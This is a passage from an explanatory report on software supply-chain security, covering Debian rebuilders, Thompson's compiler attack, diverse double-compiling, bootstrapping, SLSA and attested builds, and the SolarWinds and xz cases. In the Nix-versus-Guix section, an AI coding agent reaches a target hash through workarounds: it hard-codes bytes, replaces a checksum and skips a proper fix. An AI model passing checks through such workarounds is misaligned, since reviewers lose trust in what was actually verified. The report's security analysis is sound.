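| unstable | 97.6% | 469 | 98.0% | 515 |
| forky | 97.2% | 512 | 98.3% | 419 |
| trixie | 95.6% | 803 | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| trixie-proposed-updates | 85.0% | 19 | 91.6% | 9 |
| trixie-backports | 83.5% | 32 | 79.5% | 53 |
| trixie-security | 82.7% | 15 | 82.9% | 17 |

In the stress test, Reproducible Builds reports 95.4% for forky on amd64. A lower figure is what one would expect from the harsher test.

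Forky's rate is also about 97% on three other processor types, but 91.6% on riscv64 and 91.1% on ppc64el. Riscv64 has only 338 failing source packages, fewer than amd64, so packages that the rebuilder had not finished checking presumably account for much of its shortfall.

Security updates have one of the lowest reproducibility rates, at 82.7%, and Levsen gives no reason. If no package was still waiting for a result, the 15 failures imply a suite of only about 87 source packages, so each one moves the rate by more than a percentage point. Chance alone is still a poor explanation, because about four of the 87 would fail if they failed as often as the rest of trixie.

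More likely, the packages that need security fixes are unusual. They tend to be large programs that handle untrusted data, such as browsers and the kernel, and large programs have more places where builds can differ. The rebuilding process may also contribute, because an update can depend on packages from both trixie and the security archive, and if the worker fails to collect them, the result counts as bad. Backports, newer versions of programs adapted for trixie, have a similarly low rate and would face the same difficulty.

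About one security update in six had no matching rebuild. Users should install these updates fastest, so anyone who insists on a match will sometimes have to choose between installing an unverified fix and leaving a known flaw in place.

Users can check their own computers with debian-repro-status. On the machine in Levsen's slides, 60 of 2,268 installed packages (2.65%) were not reproducible. kpcyrd (2026) reported in *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* that every package in Debian's basic container image for unstable, a smaller system, was reproducible in June 2026.

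### Who runs the rebuilders

In May 2026, Levsen counted five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. Debian Wiki's *known rebuilderd instances* names five operators and lists public addresses for four. One of the four is reproduce.debian.net, and the others belong to someone at the company Visar Systems, someone at the company Evolix, and someone who goes by cen.

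This is fewer than the dozens of people who build Bitcoin Core, but a Bitcoin Core builder can spend one night on each release, while a Debian rebuilder has to keep up with new packages all year. Organizations with spare servers are better placed to do this than volunteers with desktop computers.

The migration rule currently depends on reproduce.debian.net. To get an altered package past the rule without an exception, an attacker would have to compromise both a Debian build machine and this rebuilder, or find a package that never matched. That is safer than relying on one machine, but people close to Debian run both the build machines and the rebuilder. Levsen asks his audience whether they really want to put all their trust in him, and invites them to set up their own rebuilders.

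### Letting a user's computer demand several matches

Debian's package manager, apt, checks that Debian has signed the list of packages it downloads from, but not whether anyone has reproduced those packages. Edge described an early plan to change this, in which Debian developers would repeat builds and add their own signatures, which the package list would refer to. Under the current approach, rebuilders outside the usual chain of developers repeat the builds.

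*repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, November 2025) introduced a program that sits between apt and the download server. The user lists trusted rebuilders and sets a threshold k. For each package, the program fetches the rebuilders' signed statements that they reproduced that exact file, and rejects the package if fewer than k have done so. This would protect a user who receives a false file that nobody else sees. Bitcoin Core leaves that case to people who check hashes by hand.

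If a user chooses all four public rebuilders and sets k to 3, an attacker needs false statements from three separate operators. But the user can't install a new package if two of the rebuilders are offline or haven't reached it yet. Setting k to 2 lets updates continue with two rebuilders missing, but then an attacker needs false statements from only two operators. With so few rebuilders, it is hard to get much security and reliability at once.

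The program lets users list packages that don't match but should be accepted without confirmation, and kpcyrd gives the Linux kernel as an example. On Levsen's machine, a user would have to list or remove 60 packages.

Counting independent parties is also harder than counting addresses, because one party can run several. In kpcyrd's example, a user enters three addresses run by only two operators. Two are at reproduce.debian.net, one for amd64 packages and one for packages that work on all processors, and the third is at another site. Grouping addresses by domain name would help, but it groups some incorrectly, and in June 2026 kpcyrd was still asking for ideas.

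The threshold program is not in ordinary use. When kpcyrd released it, he called it an experiment in how users would declare trust. The Debian Package Tracker's *rust-repro-threshold* shows version 0.1.2 in both testing and unstable, so users of those branches can install it easily, but they must connect it to apt and edit their list of download sources by hand. Its documentation, repro-threshold, warns that the chosen rebuilders can see which packages a user wants, and that a match does not protect against malicious source code, such as the backdoored 2024 release of the compression library xz.

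Every rebuilder has to download the same prebuilt compiler from Debian to match the .buildinfo file, no matter how many rebuilders a user chooses. Bitcoin's Gitian builders similarly got their compiler from Ubuntu.

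## Why matching builds can share a compromised compiler, and how to check it

Debian's rebuilders all download their compiler from Debian, so their matching results are not evidence that the compiler is clean, and adding more rebuilders with the same toolchain would not change that. Bitcoin Core's Gitian builders depended on Ubuntu in the same way, and Dong warned in CoinDesk (2019) that this gave Ubuntu "or whoever gains access to Ubuntu's signing keys" influence over the finished programs.

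Builders might hope to protect themselves by reading the compiler's source and compiling it themselves. Thompson's lecture explains why that can fail.

### Thompson's compiler

C compilers are often written in C themselves, so an existing compiler has to compile each new version. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a harmless consequence of this. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept `\v` as a name for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. At first the compiler's source has to contain the number 11, because the existing compiler doesn't recognize `\v`. After compiling that version, the programmer can replace the number with `\v` in the source, and the new compiler will fill in the 11. The number now appears nowhere in the source, but each compiler binary passes it on to the next.

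An attacker can hide malicious code in the same way:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognizes the source of the Unix login program and makes the compiled program accept an extra password.
2. Add more code that recognizes the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions.
3. Compile this source once and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Remove both additions from the source.

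Anyone who compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another corrupted compiler, which will corrupt the login program again. Wheeler (2009) reports in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson also corrupted the disassembler, the tool that shows machine code in readable form, so that it hid the changes.

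Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such an attack. Many compilers, including GCC, have a self-test that repeatedly compiles the compiler's own source and checks that the last two results match. Thompson's compiler could pass this test because it inserts the same attack each time it compiles itself.

### Simpler attacks through shared tools

Attacks as elaborate as Thompson's seem very rare, and attackers usually have easier options. Wheeler's list includes bribing someone to replace a program before its release and exploiting accidental flaws. A project with no second build should probably start with one, even if everyone uses the same compiler, because that takes less work than checking the compiler and would expose a replaced program.

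The attack's rarity is weak evidence of safety, however, because the attack is designed to go unnoticed by the people who would report it. A shared toolchain can also spread much simpler attacks. Wheeler describes Win32.Induc, a virus discovered in 2009 that modified copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled. The blog post *Ken Thompson* (2016) lists a similar attack on Apple's Xcode development tools in 2015. An attacker who can get many people to use the same infected compiler doesn't need the infection to survive when the compiler is rebuilt from clean source.

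A rebuilder with a clean compiler would expose an infection of this kind, but rebuilders who got their compilers from the same infected source would confirm each other's results. This is a reason to check the toolchain even if nobody ever repeats Thompson's attack.

### Checking a compiler with an unrelated one

Diverse double-compiling checks a compiler by rebuilding it from source with the help of an unrelated compiler. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a short message in 1998. Wheeler worked out its assumptions, proved that it works under them, and tried it.

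Call the compiler binary under test A. Its parent is the compiler that supposedly produced it, often an older version of the same program. The tester also needs a trusted compiler, T, from somewhere else. The procedure is:

1. Compile the parent's source with T. Call the result stage 1.
2. Compile A's source with stage 1. Call the result stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with A, byte for byte.

If c(s, X) means the result of compiling source s with compiler X, the test is whether

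A = c(source of A, c(source of parent, T)).

Stage 1 and the parent will almost certainly be different files, since T generates different machine code than the compiler that built the parent did. But they come from the same source, so they should behave the same way. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into different files, but both files will print 4. Here the program is a compiler and its output is the compiled version of A's source, so Stage 1 and the parent should produce identical output.

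Suppose A contains Thompson's attack. If T is clean, or at least doesn't tamper with the parent's source, stage 1 has no attack to pass on, so stage 2 is also clean and differs from A.

T has to be trustworthy only in a narrow sense. It can have bugs or even malicious code, as long as these don't affect the test's result. It can also be slow, expensive or unable to compile most other programs. Wheeler explains that a project shouldn't switch to T for all its work, because attackers would then target T. If T is used as a separate check, attackers have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways. Testers can repeat the procedure with other compilers, and Wheeler suggests that some might keep their choice of compiler secret.

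### What Wheeler proved

Wheeler's first proof establishes that if stage 2 equals A, then A corresponds exactly to its source, meaning it does what the source specifies and nothing else. The proof assumes that T compiles the parent's source correctly and that the parent's source describes a compiler that can correctly compile A's source. The tester must also compare the right files with trustworthy tools.

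The other two proofs give conditions under which an honest compiler will pass. The most important is a deterministic parent, since even a stray timestamp can make an honest compiler fail. Wheeler recommends first repeating the original build with the parent to see whether it produces A.

People still have to review the source, including the parent compiler's source if it is different. An attacker could add malicious code to one version's source and remove it from the next, leaving it in the binaries. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and recommends repeating the test for every release that will compile later ones.

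The test requires the compiler's source code, so customers cannot run it on a closed compiler such as NVIDIA's. Wheeler suggests that an outside organization with access to a vendor's source could run the test and publish the hashes.

### The compilers Wheeler tested

| Compiler under test | Trusted compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc 0.9.22, a small C compiler | GCC | Match, after two small changes to tcc |
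| Small Lisp compiler, correct version | GNU Clisp | Match |
| The same Lisp compiler, deliberately corrupted | GNU Clisp | Mismatch, as expected |
| C compiler of GCC 3.0.4 | Intel C++ Compiler 11.0 | Match, after repairs to GCC's build process |

The corrupted Lisp compiler could pass the usual self-test, but comparing it with stage 2 immediately revealed code for detecting a login program, which no uncorrupted compiler needs.

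The first attempt with tcc failed because a compiler bug made tcc choose unnecessarily long machine instructions when it compiled itself. Tcc also left two bytes uninitialized when it stored certain numbers, so their values varied. Neither problem was an attack.

GCC was harder to check. According to its documentation, a full build would recompile everything, but the build process reused one library from an earlier stage, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two compilers. Wheeler found this by working backwards from the files that differed. He also had to use the same directory name in every build because GCC stored the name in the result.

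The GCC test is persuasive evidence that the method works on a large compiler, though Wheeler used an old version partly because the Intel compiler couldn't easily compile three newer ones. He also left the assembler, linker and standard C library out of the test, so an attack in one of them could have gone unnoticed. Thompson had named the assembler as another possible hiding place. Testers can include these programs, and even the operating system, by treating them as part of the compiler, but then they need the source code for all of them.

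### Growing a compiler from 357 bytes

In bootstrapping, builders try to avoid relying on an inherited compiler. They start with a program small enough to check by hand, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and repeat this until they have a modern compiler.

Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced a collection of more than 22,000 packages whose build chain starts from a 357-byte program. Guix originally started from about 250 megabytes of precompiled programs. The 357-byte program, called hex0, does little more than turn pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Its source is a list of such pairs with comments, so a person who knows machine code can compare the source with the binary directly. According to the Guix manual, the binary can therefore count as source.

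The first steps come from the stage0 project, in which hex0 builds a series of increasingly capable translators, ending with M2-Planet, which can compile simple C. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, which consists of a Scheme interpreter written in about 5,000 lines of C and a C compiler written in Scheme. Mes then compiles a modified version of TinyCC, the small compiler that Wheeler tested as tcc. TinyCC leads to GCC 2.95.3 and then to newer versions of GCC.

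The build has to go through old software because GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8, released in 2013, and the standard C library has needed Python since 2018. Relying on old software makes it difficult to support other processors. For instance, GCC 2.95.3 doesn't support RISC-V, so the developers had to adapt later tools.

The first binary in the chain has very little room to hide Thompson's attack, but users still have to trust other parts of the system. In 2023, Guix still ran the early builds with a precompiled Scheme interpreter of about 25 megabytes, and the need to trust the Linux kernel remained an open problem. According to *2023 10 08 guix bootstrap* (2023), a set of personal notes on the process, the developers hope eventually to run the first steps without an operating system. Even then, they would have to trust the processor. Thompson warned that a well-hidden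 flaw in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

Bootstrapping and diverse double-compiling can work together. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes pnut, a C compiler from Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis. Pnut can build itself and TinyCC from readable source using any standard Unix shell, so different people could start with different shells and compare the resulting compilers.

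But builders benefit from the chain only if they run it. According to an older version of Bitcoin Core's Guix instructions, Guix automatically downloads compiled tools from the official build farm unless the user adds `--no-substitutes`. Builders who keep the default can therefore share a precompiled compiler, much as they did with Gitian. In a discussion of automatic Guix builds for Bitcoin Core, willcl-ark (2026), in *ci*, considered leaving out that farm's server because it was slow. One build then took only 15 minutes and 4 seconds, which suggests that it still got its compiled tools from somewhere else. Downloads are sensible for frequent tests, but for releases, at least a few builders should start from the seed.

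### StageX and its two signatures

StageX is a Linux distribution that supplies compilers and other tools as container images, which are packages that can run on many Linux systems. It combines bootstrapping with signatures from several people. Its maintainers, Danny Grove and Lance Vick, summarize the aim in their slides, *StageX* (2026), as "No trust in a single human or computer."

In an interview titled *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton* (Bressers, 2026), Vick says Guix was the first to build a major part of an operating system from such a small seed. StageX aims to build everything that way. Its seed is 186 bytes according to Vick, 181 according to the StageX documentation and 387 according to a StageX description from early 2024. The figures may refer to different versions, but even the largest seed is short enough to check by hand.

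StageX's *Decentralized Multi-Sig Signing* describes a release rule under which each maintainer builds a package independently, checks that its hash matches the others' results and signs it. The publishing program releases nothing if any package has fewer than two signatures. This threshold is lower than the six matching builds Bitcoin Core asks for, but it applies to every package rather than to one program. Unlike Debian's migration rule, it also requires builds to match before even the first installable version is published.

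StageX's eight maintainers use several operating systems, including Debian, Arch Linux and Fedora. This makes it less likely that one distribution's compromised tools will affect every maintainer, although these systems all run the Linux kernel. The maintainers must keep their signing keys on hardware devices that require a physical touch, or in a similarly isolated setup.

The documentation's code for the automatic check counts a package's signature files but doesn't verify them, so the check is simpler than the description of the rule suggests. The signing program is supposed to stop a maintainer from signing twice, but someone who could write directly to both the signature collection and the download server might add a fake second file. Users can catch this by checking both signatures themselves.

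### The Nix build that matched Guix

Everyone who builds from the seed still follows the same recipe. A match between two separately developed build systems would be stronger evidence, and a Bitcoin developer obtained such a match in May 2026.

In *Matching Hashes*, 0xB10C (2026) reports that a Nix build of bitcoind, the program that runs a Bitcoin node, had the same hash as the official Guix build of version 31.0 for Linux on Intel and AMD processors. Nix is a package manager with a similar philosophy to Guix, but it has its own packages, patches and bootstrap chain.

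0xB10C had started the project three years earlier, first trying to build all the dependencies from source and then to get a program of similar size. Another developer, josiebake, investigated in 2025 without making much progress. 0xB10C then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to match the official hash. 0xB10C gave the agent its own virtual machine with Nix, the source code of Bitcoin Core and Guix, the log of a Guix build, and the compiled dependencies that Guix had produced.

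Every two hours, the agent received an automatic prompt to continue, so it could resume after its usage allowance reset. It used about a week and a half of a Claude Pro subscription, partly while 0xB10C was away for the weekend. It made around 80 commits, which 0xB10C has not reviewed.

Some of those changes were workarounds. The agent hard-coded a few bytes in places such as the descriptive notes that the standard C library adds to a program. It also replaced a checksum in the debugging section of bitcoind. At one point it declined to make a proper fix, calling it a "multi-day refactor".

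The hard-coded bytes that 0xB10C mentions are probably harmless in themselves, because a few bytes of notes and a checksum leave almost no room for a backdoor. But such a checksum normally covers a separate file of debugging information, so replacing it suggests that Nix and Guix still produced different debugging files, even though the main programs matched.

The unreviewed commits matter more because the agent was trying to match a known hash and had Guix's compiled files available. If it copied one of their libraries into the Nix build, the two builds would match on that library whatever it contained. There is no sign that this happened, and anyone with Nix can repeat the build from the public repository, so it doesn't depend on files that exist only on 0xB10C's machine. But someone needs to read the recipe and confirm that it includes nothing compiled by Guix.

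If the recipe passes that review, the match will be better evidence about the toolchain than another matching Guix build would be. An attacker who had corrupted Guix's compiler to alter bitcoind would have needed Nix's compiler to make the same alteration. But both systems use GCC, so they are less diverse than the pair in Wheeler's GCC test, and a backdoor in GCC's source could affect both.

0xB10C concludes that the reproducibility seems to come from Bitcoin Core's build and doesn't depend on Guix alone. That is plausible for this one program, but the replaced checksum would probably be wrong for the next version. A more convincing test would remove the workarounds, finish the Nix recipe before the next official binary is seen, and then compare the recipe's output with that binary. The other Linux programs, such as bitcoin-cli, would also have to match, and the Windows and macOS versions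 would take much more work. 0xB10C doesn't plan to continue but suggests the project to anyone with spare AI usage.

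## The case for one hardened builder that proves what it did

0xB10C's matching Nix build came three years after the first attempt and covered one program on one type of processor. Most software has no second build. A company that ships thousands of programs can instead protect one build service well and have it sign a record of each build.

### Why most software has no second build

In a study that Reproducible Builds summarized in February 2026, Oreofe Solarin tried to build container images from 2,000 GitHub repositories. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were reproducible without changes to the build setup. With changes, the share rose to about 21%. The same summary cites a rate above 90% for the more than 80,000 packages in Nix, so a determined project can do far better. But Nix and Debian have people who look for stray timestamps, and most companies have no one doing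 that for their internal software.

Some builds are hard to make reproducible even with that effort. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phone firmware that contains a signed boot loader. Everything built on top of the boot loader changes with its signature, so builders can't easily attach the signature at the end, as Bitcoin Core's builders do.

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) goes further and argues that one unreproducible component anywhere in the chain breaks the guarantee. That claim is too strong, because Debian's rebuilders reuse the original compiled dependencies, so a rebuilt package can match the original even when its dependencies are not reproducible. Those dependencies remain unchecked, however.

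SLSA's maintainers (the name stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) also argue from scale. Securing a build platform takes expensive manual work, but checking that an artifact came from that platform is easy to automate. Once an engineer has examined one platform thoroughly, every program built there benefits, whatever its language and however untidy its build. This is the strongest part of the case, because a company could have a hardened builder working long before it made all its software reproducible.

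### What the builder signs

Provenance attestations usually use a format from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps that produce software. An in-toto statement contains an artifact's hash, the type of claim being made about it, and the claim itself. SLSA defines the claim for builds. In Arko and Asad's example, the record for a program called my-app lists the requested repository and branch, the exact revision the builder fetched, the hash of each dependency, and the identity of the builder. The revision matters because the branch may later point to different source.

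A verifier rejects the artifact if the signature is invalid or the record names an unfamiliar repository or builder.

The signing keys need careful handling. Pogorelec (2026), in *Witness*, describes an in-toto tool that signs a record of each build step and checks the record against a signed policy. The tool's tutorial uses the same key to sign the records and the policy. Anyone who stole that key could forge a record and a policy that accepts it.

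SLSA's *Build* page sets out four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the artifact was built, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building the wrong revision |
| L2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Changes to the artifact after the build |
| L3 | A hardened service that isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build by insiders, other customers or people with stolen passwords |

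The current version of SLSA, 1.2, does not require reproducible builds. Its maintainers call verified reproducible builds "one option" for meeting the requirements. Papers differ on whether SLSA requires them, probably because an early draft had a level 4 that listed reproducible builds, though with an open circle where most requirements had a tick. The maintainers later dropped that level and say a future level 4 may or may not bring the requirement back.

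Even L3 leaves the build service itself unchecked. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft meant to close this gap, states that the existing levels assume "full trust into the Build Platform". A program's build script can't reach the signing key at L3, but an attacker who controls the whole service can sign anything.

An attestation can also be accurate about a malicious file. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the December 2024 attack on the Python package Ultralytics. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded later ones with a stolen token, and those had no attestations. The attestations therefore helped investigators work out what had happened but didn't stop the first releases.

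Few users check provenance anyway. To do so, they would have to know who builds each image, which identity signs its record, and which builder and repository to expect, according to *One Signed Answer* (2026) from Kubernetes, which makes software for running containers. Kubernetes has turned to signed summaries that give users a single result to check. This is more practical, but users then also rely on whoever did the checking.

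### Google's check before a program may run

A company that runs its own software can make the check compulsory. Google does this on Borg, the internal system that runs its services, which starts more than 4 billion containers a week according to Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the normal route:

1. At least one engineer other than the author reviews a change and approves it for Google's central repository.
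2. A locked-down build service, isolated from the employees who request builds, compiles the code. It signs a record of the sources, dependencies, settings and resulting hashes.
3. Someone responsible for the service asks Borg to start the program under that service's identity, which determines what data the program can read.
4. Borg's controller compares the program with the service's policy. If the program complies, the controller issues the credentials for that identity and starts it.

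By default, the policy requires code that Google can trace to its source and that engineers have submitted to the repository. Command-line options and other settings have to go through the same review, so nobody can change what an approved program does by starting it with unreviewed settings. Changes to the policy also require a review.

The link to credentials makes the check harder to avoid, because an employee who started an unapproved program would still lack the credentials to read user data with it. An AI company could similarly release the key to its model weights only to programs that pass the check.

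In an emergency, staff can bypass the check if they give a reason, and the system then alerts the central security team. At least once a day, a separate process looks for running programs that break their policy. Where review before deployment is impractical, Google uses other controls, which it doesn't specify. Its examples of such cases include "iterative development of machine learning code". At an AI company, that description could fit much of the experimental code that reads model weights.

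Google relies on its build service, the system that enforces its policies, and the people who maintain both, whereas a rebuilding scheme relies on several independent parties. Lees and Chuvakin address this by requiring several attestations, so that an attacker who compromises the vulnerability scanner still has to satisfy the other checks. This works less well if the attacker compromises the build service, because vulnerability scans and quality tests might detect something odd about a program but don't compare it with its source.

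### Kettle and builds inside protected hardware

Attested builds reduce the need to trust the people who run the builder. Each build runs in a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of what code ran. Recent AMD and Intel processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way. The machine's operator can still shut the virtual machine down, but the hardware is supposed to stop the operator's software from reading or changing its memory.

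Kettle is an open-source system of this kind from the company Confidential.ai. When its virtual machine starts, the processor measures each component that loads, including the firmware, the kernel and its start-up options, the system image and Kettle itself. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values, each step computes

new measurement = H(old measurement ‖ hash of the component).

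A change to any component therefore changes the final measurement.

Kettle then fetches the source and dependencies, checks them against hashes that the developer fixed beforehand, and runs the project's usual build. It hashes the result and writes a SLSA provenance record. Finally, it gets a signed report from the processor, which contains the final measurement and a 64-byte field that Kettle can fill in. The first half holds the hash of the provenance record, and the second half holds a random number chosen by whoever requested the build. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.

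A user with the artifact checks that the signature traces back to AMD or Intel, that the measurement belongs to a known Kettle release, and that the hashes of the record and the artifact match. The user doesn't need to rebuild anything, and the virtual machine holds no signing key for an attacker to steal.

The user still needs to know which measurement to expect. Kettle's developers use StageX to make its virtual machine image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild the image and calculate the measurement. Hugenroth and colleagues also recommend a reproducible build for the first image of such a system. Attested builds therefore still need reproducibility, but only for the builder. A user who accepts the published measurement without rebuilding the image is trusting whoever published it.

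Arko and Asad give no timings for Kettle. Hugenroth and colleagues measured a similar prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves by building eleven programs with it. Five were packages that Debian had not made reproducible, and the largest were the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler.

| Where the build ran | All eleven programs | Clang only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | 1 h 22 min | 54 min |
| Protected machine, standard sandbox | 1 h 34 min | 63 min |
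| Protected machine, hardened sandbox | 2 h 14 min | 79 min |

The total time rose by 14% with the standard sandbox and 62% with the hardened one, plus about 42 seconds to start each protected machine. None of the programs needed source code changes, and developers typically had to edit fewer than ten lines of their build configuration. This is good evidence that a single builder can handle software that is hard to reproduce.

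The sandbox is there because the processor measures only what loads at the start, and the project's own scripts, which run later during the build, can do almost anything. The Cambridge prototype records the hash of the source and then confines the build, so that a malicious script can't change the record. Hugenroth and colleagues consider this second barrier necessary. Kettle doesn't have it yet. Arko and Asad list it as future work and argue that the chain of evidence holds without it. Hugenroth and colleagues seem right about projects with many outside dependencies, because a script that took over Kettle's virtual machine might be able to have the processor sign a false record.

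Users also have to trust the chip maker, its signing keys and its firmware. Researchers have found ways to break the integrity of AMD's protected virtual machines. Arko and Asad exclude physical attacks on the hardware, so a company that owns its build machines must still guard them against its own data-center staff.

The defenders reply that chip makers usually fix such flaws quickly. The signed report includes the firmware version, so users can reject artifacts from vulnerable machines. An attacker also has to interfere while the build is running, whereas someone who wants to steal secrets may get many chances. Hugenroth and colleagues would publish every attestation in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can secretly edit, to help people find and rebuild affected programs. All of this helps once someone has discovered the flaw, but until then a forged attestation looks the same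 as a real one.

### Proving a compilation with mathematics

In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) run a compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which doesn't rely on special hardware. The virtual machine is a program that simulates a simple processor. It turns each step of the computation into equations that only a correct run can satisfy, and uses them to produce a cryptographic proof that it followed every instruction correctly. Someone with the source, the output and the proof can then check that a particular compiler produced that output from that source.

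The compiler was ChibiCC, a teaching project of about 10,000 lines. Ron and Monperrus tested it on 200 randomly generated C programs and on individual files from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium, using a workstation with two graphics cards.

| Measurement | Random programs (200) | OpenSSL files (31) | libsodium files (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest source file | 83 KB | 9 KB | 20 KB |
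| Median ordinary compilation | 0.009 s | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Median compilation with proof | 79 s | 81 s | 82 s |
| Median time to check the proof | 50 s | 49 s | 49 s |
| Largest proof | 114 MB | 3 MB | 9 MB |

When Ron and Monperrus swapped the compiler, changed the source, edited the output or reused an old proof, verification failed every time. The method therefore works, but it is very slow. For the random programs, the median compilation took about 8,600 times as long with a proof as without one.

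Ron and Monperrus point out that the builder generates the proof only once, while many users can check it. But checking it took more than 5,000 times as long as compiling the file again. That ratio might not improve for larger programs, because the slowest check took about 20 seconds longer than the fastest, while ordinary compilation always took less than a tenth of a second. A user who has the source and the compiler would do better to rebuild. The technique is improving quickly, though, and it could already suit someone who is willing to wait a minute to avoid trusting a chip maker.

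The proof also covers only part of a normal build, up to the assembly code that other tools still have to turn into a program. Ron and Monperrus also chose library files that ChibiCC could handle. Users don't have to trust the builder or any hardware, but they still have to trust the cryptography, the virtual machine's code and the compiler. If the compiler contained Thompson's attack, the proof would correctly show that this corrupted compiler had produced the output.

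### Where the two camps part

SLSA's maintainers want few trusted platforms because each one gives attackers another target. Each added platform does increase the risk if it can release software by itself. If attackers have a 1% chance of secretly controlling any given platform, the chance that at least one of three is compromised is about 3%. But if all three must produce the same file before a release, attackers need to control all of them, and the chance falls to 0.01³, or one in a million, provided the break-ins are independent.

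SLSA's maintainers doubt that the rebuilders would be independent. If all the rebuilders use the same software and it has a flaw that a build request can trigger, one attacker could compromise them all. In the worst case, three builders would be no safer than one, so the real chance that all three are compromised is between one in a million and 1%.

The camps also worry about different failures. Supporters of rebuilding fear a compromised builder whose attestations look normal. Muto and Suzaki (2026), in *Attestable Build Chain*, object that matching outputs don't verify what happened during the builds, and they would add hardware evidence. This objection is fairly weak for someone who only wants to run the program, because if one clean machine produced the same file, it doesn't matter what happened on the others.

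The single builder has a clearer advantage when the source code is secret. SLSA's maintainers consider showing such code to several outside rebuilders unacceptable in many cases, and they expect separate rebuilders within one company to cost too much. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a protected builder that publishes hashes of the private source and a measurement of the finished program without revealing either. Outsiders would learn that the program was built from that source, but they would still need someone they trust to read the source, judge whether it is safe, and confirm its hash.

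The two approaches can be combined. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build on protected hardware from several chip makers and accepting the result only if all the files match. Users would then be safe as long as at least one maker's hardware was sound, and they wouldn't need to know which. But this would require making the program reproducible, which attested builds were meant to avoid. A company could reasonably do that work for its compilers, its build service and the few programs that handle its most valuable secrets, and rely on attestations for everything else.

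## Which attacks a second build exposes and how independent the builders must be

A second build can expose an attack only if the released file differs from what the source would produce on a clean machine. Some past attacks met this condition and others did not. Attackers tampered with SolarWinds' Orion during the build, with the xz compression software through its official source archive, and with LiteLLM, a popular AI tool, through stolen credentials.

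### A source file swapped during the build

Companies and government agencies use Orion to manage their networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a report from a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes malware that the attackers had installed on a build server. The malware checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with an altered copy before the compiler read it, and restored the original when the build finished. The attackers took care that their copy would compile without errors or new warnings, because a failed build would have led developers to look for the cause.

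SolarWinds customers received the backdoor from about March 2020, and nobody discovered it until December. In the Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021), Wheeler notes that installing only signed software and keeping it up to date did nothing to protect them, because the altered version was signed and was the newest. He recommends hardening build machines but is not certain that this would have stopped the attack. The only strong countermeasure he knows of is for independent organizations to repeat the build.

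A clean machine would have produced a different file from the same repository, but the mismatch would have been evidence of tampering only if Orion's builds were already reproducible. The second machine would also have had to be out of the attackers' reach. If they had installed the same malware on another SolarWinds server, the two altered builds could have matched.

A hardened builder such as Kettle might have worked as well, because malware on the host shouldn't be able to swap a file inside its protected virtual machine. But attackers who controlled an ordinary build service could have made it sign a record that named the clean source.

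### Harmful code in the official archive

Most Linux distributions include xz. A person or group using the name Jia Tan spent about three years gaining its maintainer's trust, then published two versions with a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on other people's servers. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found it because remote logins had become slow. He timed a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

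The attacker had split the backdoor in two. The machine code was in the public repository, disguised as test data. The instructions that unpacked it and added it to the program were only in the release archive, the compressed copy of the source that maintainers publish with each version. Many distributions compile that archive rather than the repository. In a follow-up message, Freund (2024) explained that a build from the repository would not have activated the backdoor.

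Rebuilders who started from the archive would therefore have reproduced the backdoor. A hardened builder would have failed in the same way, because it would have correctly recorded the archive's hash. Both approaches check what happens after someone has chosen the source, and this source already contained the backdoor.

In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) proposes building xz twice, once from the archive and once from GitHub's snapshot of the repository. If the archive's extra files are harmless, the finished programs should match. They matched when Malka tried this with a clean version on NixOS, a Linux distribution based on Nix.

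The NixOS builds from the archive and the repository also matched for the backdoored version. The backdoor activated only in builds of Debian packages or of RPM packages, the format Fedora uses, so neither NixOS build contained it. When Malka changed one setting to imitate an RPM build, the library made from the archive grew to 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the one made from the repository. Comparing the two builds can therefore detect a backdoor, but each distribution has to do it in its own build environment because an attacker can choose which distributions to target.

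It also needs software that builds reproducibly. Malka rebuilt the core packages from 17 snapshots of the Nix collection, taken between 2017 and 2023, and xz was reproducible in all of them. In 12 of the snapshots, one or two other core packages were not.

Jia Tan could have defeated the comparison by putting the missing instructions in the repository, which he had permission to change. Both builds would then have contained the backdoor. But anyone who followed the repository's history could have seen the instructions, which is presumably why he left them out. Malka's check pushes attackers to put malicious changes in the code that reviewers read, but reviewers still have to notice those changes.

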